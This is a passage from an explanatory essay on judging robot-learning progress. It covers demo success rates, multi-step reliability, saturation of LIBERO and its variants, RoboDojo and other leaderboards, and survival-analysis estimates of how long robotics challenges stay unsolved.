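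Few demos come with anything like this, perhaps because major companies have too much to lose and too little to gain from open comparison, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues. Shared testing can go wrong too. Some teams that volunteered to compare models on RoboArena often didn't finish their comparisons, and a team that does this could drop the ones it is losing. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* discusses this as benchmark hacking. In company results, a reader should look for the total number of attempts and some sign that the team fixed it in advance, because a percentage with neither is hard to use.

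### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks are much harder than their individual steps suggest. If a task has twenty steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Getting the whole task to 90% would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

The steps of a task are rarely fully independent. If the same few trials fail at every step, perhaps because the object is slippery, the whole task could succeed as often as 95% of the time. If every failure falls in a different trial, the success rate for the whole task could be as low as zero. In robotics, a clumsy early step also tends to make the next one harder, a problem known in imitation learning as compounding error.

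Recovering from failures can raise the success rate a lot. If the robot notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 95% of the time. Retrying only helps when a failed step leaves things as they were, so it helps a robot that drops a towel but not one that breaks an egg.

Separate clips of each step are poor evidence that a robot can do the whole task. Rivière and Denain found robots that could load a dishwasher, wipe a counter or put dishes away, but none that had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish.

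### Speed against a person

Rivière and Denain estimate that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task. They argue that this matters less than it seems in a home, where the owner can be out while the robot works, and that elsewhere robots can make up for being slow by working long hours. Any claim of success should still include the robot's speed, because the success rate depends on how much time the tester allows.

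The Toyota team's robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped every run at a fixed time, while the people running the real trials decided when to give up. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the real success rate fell to a level similar to that in simulation.

Companies also tend not to say which person they compare the robot with. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot needs about twenty times as long as a human to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Holson allowed the robot up to ten times as long as he took himself and accepted a video of that task, so either he folds slowly or the winning run was faster than the ones Rivière and Denain had in mind. A published human time for the same shirt would show which explanation is right.

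### New objects and places

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that a robot might pour a glass of wine in a demo, but that pouring from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder. A single demo can't show that a robot has that range, but it can sometimes show that the robot lacks it. In Physical Intelligence's videos of a robot using a key, Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.

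It helps to ask whether the test objects appeared in the training recordings, and who chose those objects. A developer that picks its own new objects can pick easy ones, even without meaning to.

The number of places matters as much as the number of trials. A thousand folds in one kitchen give a precise success rate for that kitchen but hardly any information about other kitchens. If a robot's makers try it in three new homes and it works well in all of them, the same interval as before for the share of homes where it would work well runs from 29% to 100%.

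### The Toyota Research Institute comparison

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* is one of the most careful real-robot evaluations so far, and Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat and colleagues later published it in *Science Robotics*. The team used 1,800 real runs on pairs of tabletop arms and more than 47,000 simulated runs to compare networks trained from scratch on one task with networks pretrained on about 1,700 hours of recordings and then fine-tuned.

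Each network got 50 runs per real task and usually 200 per simulated one. For each real starting arrangement, the researchers ran every network in random order before moving to the next arrangement, so that changes in conditions such as lighting would affect all the networks about equally. The operator, who didn't know which network was running, put the objects back in the same places by lining them up with a picture of the intended scene laid over the live camera view. The operator also answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. The statistical tests for differences between networks corrected for the number of comparisons.

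The fine-tuned networks' advantage over the networks trained from scratch grew in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks from pretraining under normal conditions, and on 10 with different lighting, colours and camera positions. The team also tried five long real-world tasks that were new to the pretrained model, such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel and coring and slicing an apple. The fine-tuned networks had a clearly higher success rate on only two but clearly higher task progress on four, so counting only complete successes would have hidden much of the difference.

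The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. A laboratory would need around 390 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points between two models that succeed about half the time. A forecaster should probably treat a ten-point improvement reported from 20 runs as no evidence either way.

The study's intervals don't cover the luck involved in training, since a second network trained on the same data might do better or worse. The researchers also avoided changes to the scene that would have made the robots fail too often. That was reasonable for comparing networks, but the results in unfamiliar conditions probably overstate how well the robots would do in real homes. After the tests, the researchers found a coding error that had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. A smaller check in simulation suggested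 that fixing it made little difference under normal conditions and helped the pretrained model in unfamiliar ones. The run-by-run results are public in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), so other researchers can check the statistics.

### Turning a claim into a forecasting question

"A robot can fold laundry" is a bad forecasting question because two people can watch the same video and disagree about the answer. A good question has a resolution rule, which is a written test for whether the answer is yes or no. One writer at Epoch AI set such a rule when forecasting which parts of their job AI would take over. A task counted as done only if the writer would want to use the result in practice. For moving an article from Google Docs onto two websites, the writer forecast a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task by the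 end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The rule is clear enough for a personal forecast, but strangers betting on it would have to trust the writer's judgment.

Rivière and Denain's definition of basic laundry folding is a good starting point for robots. It lists the types of item, allows up to ten times the human time and asks for folding that an average person would find satisfactory. It doesn't set a number of trials, so one success and dependable service could both seem to satisfy it. Splitting the claim in two fixes this. The first question is about first success:

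> By 31 December 2028, will anyone publish an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot folding a basket of 20 clean items without human help? The items start in a tangled heap and include a fitted sheet, a long-sleeved shirt and an inside-out T-shirt. The robot may take up to ten times as long as an adult takes with the same basket. A judge named in advance decides whether the folding would satisfy an average person.

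The second is about reliability:

> By 31 December 2028, will a tester with no financial stake in the developer report that one robot model folded at least 95% of 300 such baskets to the same standard and within the same time limit? The tester chooses at least 30 homes where the developer has never recorded data, and fixes the number of baskets before starting. A basket counts as a failure if a person helps or any item is left unfolded.

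These could easily resolve years apart. A developer who films twenty attempts could expect to get the first video from a robot that finishes one basket in twenty. If items fail independently, that robot succeeds on about 86% of items. To finish 95% of baskets, it would need to succeed on about 99.7%, a failure rate roughly fifty times lower. Even at the 99.1% success rate that Sunday reports for ACT-2, a robot would finish only about 83% of baskets this size, if that figure is per item.

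A threshold on the observed success rate is fairer than a requirement of 300 perfect baskets in a row. A robot that succeeds with 99.5% of baskets would meet that requirement only about 22% of the time, so the question would often resolve "no" for a robot that most people would call reliable.

Before publishing either question, its author should check that nobody has already met the rule, as IHMC nearly had with Holson's first door. The author should also say how to treat a claim that the judge hasn't accepted by the deadline, since RobotEra's orange claim is still unaccepted. The reliability question can also resolve "no" simply because nobody paid to test 300 baskets in 30 homes. One remedy is to make the forecast conditional on someone running the test, and to ask separately how likely that is.

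## How to read scores on shared robot benchmarks

Hardly anyone will pay to test a robot on 300 baskets of laundry in 30 homes, so forecasters mostly have to use scores from shared benchmarks, which are cheap to run and have fixed rules. But a score can climb to nearly 100% without robots getting much better at what the forecaster cares about. This has happened with LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models.

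### LIBERO from 2023 to 2026

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing at a time. In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the right bowl by its location. In the Object suite, it picks up and places a different object in each task. In the Goal suite, the objects and their positions stay the same and the task changes. The other 100 tasks mix all of these variations, and ten of them form a suite of longer tasks called LIBERO-Long. Most papers now report the average over Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, so the usual LIBERO score covers only 40 of the 130 tasks.

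LIBERO was originally built to study forgetting. A network learned the tasks one after another, and the researchers checked how well it still did the earlier ones. The best of the main networks scored 48% on LIBERO-Long and 70% on the Object suite. These first published scores are a poor starting point for a graph because they average the success rate at 11 points during training, including the very start.

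Later researchers mostly dropped the one-after-another rule and trained on a whole suite at once. On this easier version, the leading scores rose quickly and then stopped:

| Date | Result | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model | 76.5% |
| 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT, the same model with a new fine-tuning recipe | 97.1% |
| July 2026 | Six released models, tested side by side | 96.5–98.1% |

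The first two scores come from *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026). The failure rate fell about eightfold between them, although both systems started from the same pretrained model. The new fine-tuning recipe mainly changed how the model produces movements, so that it outputs a whole sequence at once, as continuous numbers. The fastest part of the rise in LIBERO scores was therefore due to better fine-tuning, and it is weak evidence that robots had learned anything more general.

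LIBERO is now saturated, with the best scores so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the systems. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran each model 6,000 times and found only 1.58 percentage points between the top and bottom models. The researchers still list the highest score, 98.1% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, as awaiting verification. Most LIBERO papers use 2,000 runs per model, and at a success rate of 97%, two models then have to differ by about 1.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

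### What happens when the test changes

The models are tested on the same tasks they were trained on, so a score of 97% is less impressive than it would be on new tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the tests use the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training recordings. Only the starting positions differ, usually by too little to see.

LIBERO-PRO, a variant by Zhou and colleagues, makes larger changes. It alters the colour, texture or size of objects, moves them, rewords the instruction, asks for a different task or changes the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues ran three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, 50 times per task. All three had scored above 90% on the standard version, but their scores fell sharply when the objects moved or the task changed. On the Goal suite with objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero and π0.5 scored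 38%. In one test, the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup and asked for the dressing, and the robot picked up the soup. It also carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised movements and layouts. A newer paper, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), supports a milder version of this conclusion. It tested π0.5 and the newer GR00T-N1.7 after correcting how LIBERO-PRO delivers its instructions. Both models performed better when the correct movement stayed the same, as with reworded instructions or a new colour, than when a different movement was needed. When objects swapped places or the task changed, the success rate was at least 42 points below the standard score in every suite.

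In 381 specially designed test runs, π0.5 repeated a behaviour from its training in 69% of them, either for the original task or for another one, and flailed in only 4%. It could still follow an object that had moved by 10 cm, so it was not blindly replaying joint angles. The model seems to use the instruction to select a familiar routine and the cameras to help steer it, sometimes towards the wrong object.

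This failure comes at least partly from the training data. When Chen, Hou and colleagues added examples in which the same instruction required a different movement, π0.5's success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, a similar change in training raised success at unfamiliar positions from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. A low LIBERO-PRO score is therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned model tested lacks a skill, but much weaker evidence that models of its type can't learn it.

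LIBERO-Plus is a larger variant with about 10,000 test configurations. It changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. Wang, Rao and colleagues' six models averaged between 70.7% and 85.3% on the changes other than wording. Lighting changes hardly mattered, with an average score of 95%, but the average was 58% for camera changes and 60% for changes to the robot's starting pose. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell from first place on the standard test to fifth. On a separate set of reworded instructions, the models scored between 51% and 82%. The standard score is therefore a poor guide even to how the models rank under changed conditions, although six models are too few to measure the relationship well.

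Changing only the equipment can lower scores similarly. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept every task the same but altered things like the camera mount, the calibration and the wear on the gripper pads. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle of five severity levels, and to 50.9% at the highest. A model with extra training on LIBERO-Plus's changes did better than a related model without that training when the camera moved, but no better when the fault was invisible in the images, such as a miscalibrated arm. Training on a variant can raise the score on that variant without making the robot robust in general.

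It is hard to say exactly how much better the newer models are, because published scores for the same named model can differ. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists LIBERO-Plus scores of 68.8% for π0, 77.4% for π0.5 and 89.5% for π0.5 with an additional method called AXIS. But Wang, Rao and colleagues' figures for π0.5 average 85.4% over the same seven kinds of change. That eight-point difference is five times the spread among the six leading models on the standard test. The largest gap is in the robot category, where one table has 42% and the other 75%. Different fine-tuned copies of the model or different test software could explain the discrepancy.

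### How much of the score a lookup can get

Robot pretraining isn't needed for a high LIBERO score. VLA-0 starts from an ordinary vision-language model and learns to write robot movements as plain numbers, and Kadam and Parsa note that it reportedly beats several more complex designs on LIBERO. In Physical Intelligence's Humanoid Olympics tests, a model without robot pretraining never completed a task. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a model has had robot pretraining, which seems to have mattered most for those chores.

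In November 2026, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, went further and removed the trained controller altogether. They stored every second frame from 1,693 LIBERO recordings, about 137,000 in all, together with the movements that the operator made next. At each step, their program compares the current situation with the stored ones. The comparison covers the camera images, the arm's pose, the instruction, the time since the start and the recent past. The program then takes the 13 closest matches, with at most one from each recording, and blends their movements:

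$$\pi(q)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{a}_i, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-d(q,i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d(q,j)/\tau}}$$

Here $q$ is the current situation, $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the movements stored with match $i$, and $d(q,i)$ is the distance between the current situation and that match. Closer matches have more weight, and the constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An image network trained on ordinary photographs turns the camera views into numbers for the comparison, and no part of the system is trained to control a robot.

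This lookup succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 runs. The researchers then tried it and nine public models on the same 420 LIBERO-Plus variants:

| System | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus subset |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| Lookup | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| Evo-1 | 95.4% | 71.4% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0 | 71.9% | 42.9% |
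| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |

Only π0.5 and MolmoAct2 beat the lookup on the changed tasks, and MolmoAct2's lead is far too small to distinguish from chance in 420 runs. The lookup needs many examples to score well. With a tenth of the recordings, its standard score fell to 77.4%. It also lost 27 points when it didn't use the instruction.

These results show that a score of about 92% requires no more than reusing examples. They don't prove that the trained models work by lookup, though Grachev and colleagues did find that the models' movements stay close to recorded ones. The LIBERO-Plus result is more surprising, because researchers often treat that benchmark as a test of generalization. Many of its changes affect how the scene looks but leave the recorded movement nearly right, which suits lookup. LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions should be much harder for lookup,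 because the stored movements for the instruction lead to the wrong place.

### RoboDojo

Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in July, describes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups. Each task comes with 100 recorded examples, except in the Open group, where the robot has to apply familiar skills to new instructions without any. Each task gets 50 runs, and the benchmark reports both a success rate and a score with partial credit. In the Generalization group, half the runs have new backgrounds, lighting and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter. The organisers also run each submission on hidden layouts to catch systems tuned to the public ones.

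π0.5, which scores about 97% on LIBERO, had an official success rate of 6.9% on RoboDojo on 3 November 2026, according to *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026). Scores at the top have risen very fast. The leader on 15 September, PatchWAM, succeeded in 23.6% of runs. By about 1 November, the top entry was Auriga, in which a general-purpose language model (GPT-6 Astra) controls the robot through a set of measuring and checking tools. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) compares it with GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines an AI agent with a model that predicts future images as well as movements:

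| Group | Tasks | What it tests | Auriga | GO-3 Nano Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | New scenes and objects | 48.9% | 33.7% |
| Memory | 6 | Using something seen earlier | 93.0% | 63.7% |
| Precision | 8 | Accurate placement and insertion | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Many dependent steps | 45.2% | 53.5% |
| Open | 8 | Instructions with no recorded examples | 63.1% | 55.3% |
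| Average of groups | 42 | | 57.7% | 56.4% |

The overall score weights each group of tasks equally, so one Memory task counts twice as much as one Generalization task. Without the Memory group, GO-3 Nano Preview would lead by about 55% to 49%. For forecasting when robots will insert plugs, the Precision row is much more useful than the overall ranking. The drop in score from familiar to randomized scenes is also informative. It was 6.7 points for Auriga, 31.7 for GO-3 Nano Preview, and 33.9 for VPP2, another leading entry.

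The highest reported score, about 84%, came later still, in November. *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached it with AI agents that write robot programs, try them out and revise them. It shouldn't be compared directly with Auriga's score, because Auriga had a single attempt at each scene and no practice on the task. A score reached through practice is more relevant to a developer who can let a robot practise for days than to a householder who wants it to do an unfamiliar job now, for whom a result like Auriga's is more useful.

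RoboDojo also has 18 tasks on real robots, with ten trials each. Three judges score the trials independently under a double-blind procedure. *SLA* (2026) reports one model's results from November. On one type of robot, the model averaged 38% over six tasks. It stored an object in a safe in all ten trials but never made bread.

### BEHAVIOR, RoboArena and RoboChallenge

BEHAVIOR is a Stanford challenge made up of long, simulated household activities. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, a measure of task progress based on the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. If a task has several acceptable end states, the robot gets credit for the one it came closest to.

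Robot Learning Collective led the private test in December 2025, with a Q-score of 0.26 and full success in 12.4% of runs, according to Wizwand's *Robot Learning on BEHAVIOR 2025 (private)*. The third-placed team, SimpleAI Robot, had nearly as many full successes, 10.8%, but a Q-score of only 0.16. If a full success counts as 1, the leader's failed runs achieved about 16% of their goals and SimpleAI Robot's about 6%, so the leader looks closer to its next successes than the success rates alone suggest. Because RoboDojo scores rose so fast in 2026, these year-old results are a poor estimate of what robots can do now.

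RoboArena's volunteers compare models on real arms, mostly by having them pick things up and put them somewhere. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated $R_A$ should beat one rated $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. In June 2026, models from the Chinese start-up Spirit and the DreamZero project were near the top, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. Spirit's position rested on few comparisons, and the site now marks such ratings. That month Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, confirmed on behalf of the maintainers that they had found some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps against it. It makes sense to wait until a new leader has many comparisons from people outside its own team.

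Ratings like these can still help validate cheaper tests. NVIDIA reports that models' rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with their rankings on RoboArena. This supports using RoboLab to choose between models, but a robot that succeeds 27% of the time in simulation won't necessarily succeed as often on a real table.

RoboChallenge also uses real robots, but it gives each model a fixed set of tasks. Its Table30 set has 30 tabletop tasks, and each model gets ten runs per task. With 300 runs, an overall success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way, but the rate for a single task is very rough. RoboChallenge publishes videos of the runs, so outsiders can check the scoring. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* did this in March 2026, using an automatic evaluator to measure how far each run got.

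### How far a score should move a forecast

A score should move a forecast only if it would be less likely from a robot that can't do the job in question. In terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{robot can do the job})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{robot cannot})}$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can tidy unfamiliar kitchens, then learns that it scored 97% on LIBERO. Perhaps 95% of capable models would score that well, but so would 80% of incapable ones, so the forecast should rise only to about 23%. Suppose instead that the model succeeds in half of RoboDojo's randomized scenes, which 60% of capable models and 15% of incapable ones would do. The forecast should then rise from 20% to 50%. These percentages are guesses, but writing them down helps the forecaster avoid giving too much weight to a score that almost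 every new model gets.

The best way to estimate the denominator is to find out what a crude method scores, such as the lookup's 92% on LIBERO. If nobody has tried a crude method on a benchmark, a high score there deserves less confidence, especially if the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes.

Two scores are comparable only if the systems were tested under the same conditions, including the amount of practice and the time allowed. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes a system whose RoboDojo success rate rose from 31% to 47% when its limit went from 60 commands to 240, after seeing one example of each task in both cases. A forecaster who compared the 47% with another system's score under a tighter limit could mistake the effect of the extra commands for greater capability.

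A jump in the leading score should raise the estimate of what robots can do today. But it is weaker evidence of how fast scores are growing when the kind of system has changed, as it did on RoboDojo between September and November.

The result on the task most similar to the one being forecast should usually count for more than the average. *ReWeave* (2026) describes a system that averaged 58% on RoboDojo, slightly above Auriga's official figure, and stacked bowls in nine of ten runs. It folded clothes in none of ten, and that result is more useful for a forecast about laundry, although it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%.

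## How to estimate the time to a solution from past challenges

A benchmark score describes what a robot can do now. To forecast when a robot will first do some new task, it helps to know how long earlier challenges stayed open. Few robotics challenges have had both a clear start date and a clear rule for success, so the record is short:

| Challenge | Posed | Task | First success | What followed |
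|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Grand Challenge | 2002–03 | Drive more than 130 miles of desert with nobody on board, in under ten hours | October 2005, after every entrant failed in March 2004 | DARPA moved on to city streets |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | May 2006 | Drive about 60 miles through mock city traffic in under six hours | November 2007 | Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 |
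| DARPA Robotics Challenge | April 2012 | Do eight disaster-response jobs within an hour, with human operators on a poor radio link | June 2015 | IHMC, the runner-up, won Holson's first door medal in 2025 |
| Amazon Picking Challenge | 2014 | Pick ordered items off a warehouse shelf | No pass mark; the 2015 winner picked 10 of 12 items | Harder versions in 2016 and 2017, after which Amazon stopped |
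| RoboCup's long-term goal | 1997 | Beat the human World Cup champions at football with a team of humanoids by 2050 | None | Yearly tournaments between robots |

An early failure can be a poor guide to how long a challenge will take to solve. In the first Grand Challenge, in 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless run across the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle got about seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished the second race, and all but one of the 23 finalists went further than the best vehicle of 2004. A forecaster working just after the first race would have had no successes to learn from and would probably have predicted a much longer wait.

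Fixed race days can also make the recorded time to a solution too long, by as much as a year and a half. For example, a team whose car was ready in spring 2005 had to wait until October to prove it.

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, three of the 23 teams in the final completed all eight jobs, which included driving a car, opening a door and cutting a hole in a wall. Human operators made some of the robots' decisions. IHMC's humanoid opened a door with an operator's help in 2015, and the institute won Holson's medal for an autonomous run ten years later. Somebody could have managed the autonomous version sooner if there had been a prize, but the solution date for "opening a door" can still be very different depending on whether a person may help.

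Amazon's contest had no pass mark, so a forecaster has to choose one afterwards to get a time to solution. In 2016 the winning robot picked about 100 items an hour and failed on roughly one in six, while a person picked about 400 an hour. Amazon made the contest harder for 2017, and teams first saw half of the items less than an hour before their run. Depending on the pass mark, the challenge was solved in less than a year or was still unsolved when Amazon ended it.

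RoboCup has a clear goal, but nobody is near it. Its tournaments measure robots against other robots. Tsinghua University reports that its Hephaestus team won the large humanoid final at the 2026 RoboCup China Open 8–2, but that score doesn't show how either team would do against people.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The Beijing games are newer and produce a figure every year. News reports give several times for the 100 metres in 2026 because robots broke the record three times in five days. Fortune (2026) reports the opening day's 9.39 seconds, and Understanding AI reports 8.86, which a robot ran on 25 August. The winner of the next day's final took 8.64 seconds, according to the official results in the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) and Live Science (2026). The Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) originally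 put that run at 8.84 seconds and then corrected it.

The robots have improved greatly since the first games, and not only in sprinting. The high-jump figures come from the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing*.

| Event | 2025 winner | Best in 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.5 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times as fast |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 2.8 times as fast |
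| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 2.88 m | 3 times as high |

If someone had posed the challenge "run 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt" at the end of the 2025 games, it would have been solved in twelve months. The rules became stricter in that time, as the Beijing government (2026) announced in April that the 100 metres would be fully autonomous. *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games* (Wang, 2025) reports that the 2025 winner, Tiangong, was already the only entrant running without remote control, so the change makes little difference to the comparison of winning times. All three 2026 records belong to Tiangong Ultra, a model from the Beijing developer X-Humanoid. The fall in the winning time is therefore mostly evidence of how fast one developer's sprinter improved.

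Success in a sprint is also poor evidence that a robot can do chores. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) points out that a running track is predictable and the finish line doesn't change shape, while a shirt moves every time the robot touches it. The sprinters were also hardly fit for regular work. After the final, sparks flew from some of them, and the Associated Press reports that nearly all left the track on stretchers.

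The household event, first held in 2026, is closer to what Holson had in mind. Global Times (2026) describes the scoring for the 38 teams: 75 points for tidying a living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. At some point a voice tells the robot to stop, fetch a parcel from the door and then carry on. Judges deduct points for collisions and dropped items. If a person steps in even once, the whole run counts as remote control and the score is halved.

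A score alone therefore doesn't show whether a robot was autonomous or had a human operator. A perfect run with an operator would get 150 points, and so would an autonomous robot that earned only half of the marks. An autonomous robot that did the first two jobs perfectly and skipped the laundry would get 175, more than the perfect run with an operator. Anyone using these scores to track progress needs to know which mode each team used, and so far there is only one year of results.

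Two other contests overlap with Holson's second list. In the hotel event, robots had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock towels and water, clear the dirty linen and make the bed. In the hammering event, according to CCTV News' *视频丨钉钉固定、拆箱拆包……机器人从“能走能跳”迈向“能干细活* (2026), the robot held a hammer in its right hand and a nail in its left, and had five minutes to drive as many nails as it could into marked points on a soft board. Crooked nails didn't count, and the chief judge said many went in at a slant. A team from the robot maker AgiBot won.

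Holson's challenge is for a robot to drive one nail flush into wood with a standard hammer. A robot that drove several straight nails into a soft board might already be able to do that, or it might lack the strength. CCTV News doesn't give the number of nails or say whether the robots worked alone. The task is still unsolved on record, but possibly only because no one has sent Holson a video.

### Estimating a rate when some tasks are still open

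Averaging the times of only the solved challenges gives an estimate that is too short, because it leaves out the unsolved ones, which are the slow ones. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some of the patients are still alive. They know only that each of those patients survived at least until the end of the trial. Statisticians call such cases censored, and the methods for handling them are called survival analysis.

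For robot challenges, a task is censored if it is still unsolved when the forecaster reads the record. If it has been open for ten months, its time to solution is more than ten months, which is useful to know even though the exact time is unknown.

The simplest model assumes that every open task has the same chance of being solved each month, however long it has been open. Call this rate $\lambda$. The probability that a task is still unsolved after $t$ months is then

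$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

A task solved at time $t$ contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the likelihood of the record, and a task still open at time $t$ contributes $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying these together for $d$ solved tasks and any number of open ones gives

$$L(\lambda)=\lambda^{d}\,e^{-\lambda E}$$

where $E$ is the exposure, the total time that all the tasks spent open. The value of $\lambda$ that makes the record most likely is the one where the derivative of $\ln L$ is zero:

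$$\frac{d}{\lambda}-E=0,\qquad \hat\lambda=\frac{d}{E}$$

The estimated solution rate, $\hat\lambda$, is the number of solutions divided by the task-months of exposure. Half of the tasks should be solved by the median time, $\ln 2/\hat\lambda$, or about $0.69/\hat\lambda$ months.

Including an unsolved challenge can change the estimate a lot, as the DARPA contests and RoboCup show. The three DARPA challenges took roughly 3, 1.5 and 3.2 years, which gives a rate of 3 solutions in 7.7 years and a median time to a solution of about 1.8 years. Adding RoboCup's 29 years without a solution raises the median to about 8.5 years. Neither median is much use for forecasting, because a single rate doesn't describe both kinds of challenge well. RoboCup's founders deliberately chose a goal half a century away, while DARPA chose goals that it hoped somebody would reach within a few years.

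### The calculation for Holson's tasks

Holson's lists suit the method better because each has fifteen tasks, posed on the same day by the same person. He posted the first in early September 2025. Counting from 8 September and reading the record in mid-January 2026, when he published the second list, gives this exposure:

| Tasks | Solved | Months open, per task | Task-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-knob door (IHMC) | 16 October 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
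| Ten tasks (Physical Intelligence) | 22 December 2025 | 3.4 | 34.5 |
| Rolling socks (Sunday) | By mid-January 2026 | 4.2 at most | 4.2 |
| Push door, dress shirt and orange | Still open | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| Total | 12 solved | | About 53 |

Twelve solutions in 53 task-months is a rate of 0.23 a month, which gives a median time to solution of 3.0 months. A one-week error in the start date would change the median by about a week. A cruder check needs no model. The eighth solution came on 22 December, so more than half of the fifteen tasks were solved within three and a half months.

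The estimated time gets longer if the forecaster includes later months. By 5 December 2026 the three remaining tasks had been open for almost 15 months each, and Holson is not known to have accepted a solution to any of them. The exposure rises to 85 task-months, the rate falls to 0.14 solutions per task-month, and the median becomes 4.9 months. If he accepts the orange that RobotEra says it peeled in April, the total becomes 13 solutions in 77 task-months, and the median becomes 4.1 months.

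A constant rate shouldn't drift like this. At 0.23 a month, each leftover task had only about a 9% chance of staying open from January to December, and the chance that all three would do so was less than one in a thousand. The model is wrong for these tasks because robots do the easy ones first, so the longer a task has been open, the more likely it is to be difficult or neglected. The leftover tasks include a shirt that needs a smaller gripper and a door that perhaps nobody has attempted.

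The second list has no solutions, so the estimated rate is zero, and taken literally that would mean never. It is more sensible to ask how high the rate could be without making the silence surprising. The usual choice is the rate at which a record with no solutions would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda E}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{E}\approx\frac{3}{E}$$

When Understanding AI checked the fifteen tasks in early September 2026, they had been open for a little over seven months. Seven months for fifteen tasks is 105 task-months, so the upper bound on the solution rate was 0.029 per task per month, and the median time to a solution was at least two years. Counting from mid-January to 5 December gives about 160 task-months, an upper bound of 0.019 and a median of at least three years.

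By these figures, robots solved the first list at least twelve times as fast as the second. The second list is harder, but most of the difference comes from treating thirty tasks as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

### One company solved ten tasks at once

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so that solving one doesn't affect when the others are solved. But Physical Intelligence announced ten solutions on one day, all using one pretrained model and probably much the same team and robots. If the company had been busy with something else that autumn, all ten tasks might have stayed open.

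The estimate depends heavily on one company's decision to work on a blogger's challenge. Without that company, the record has two solutions by mid-January in about 61 task-months, which gives a rate of 0.033 a month and a median time to solution of 21 months instead of three. The first list would then have looked only a little faster than the upper bound for the second list in September.

A rough correction is to count successful entrants instead of solved tasks. Three organisations solved something on the first list in 4.2 months, and none has done so on the second list in 10.6 months. Suppose that the two lists really attract successful entrants at the same rate. Then the chance that all three would turn up during the first list's 4.2 months is

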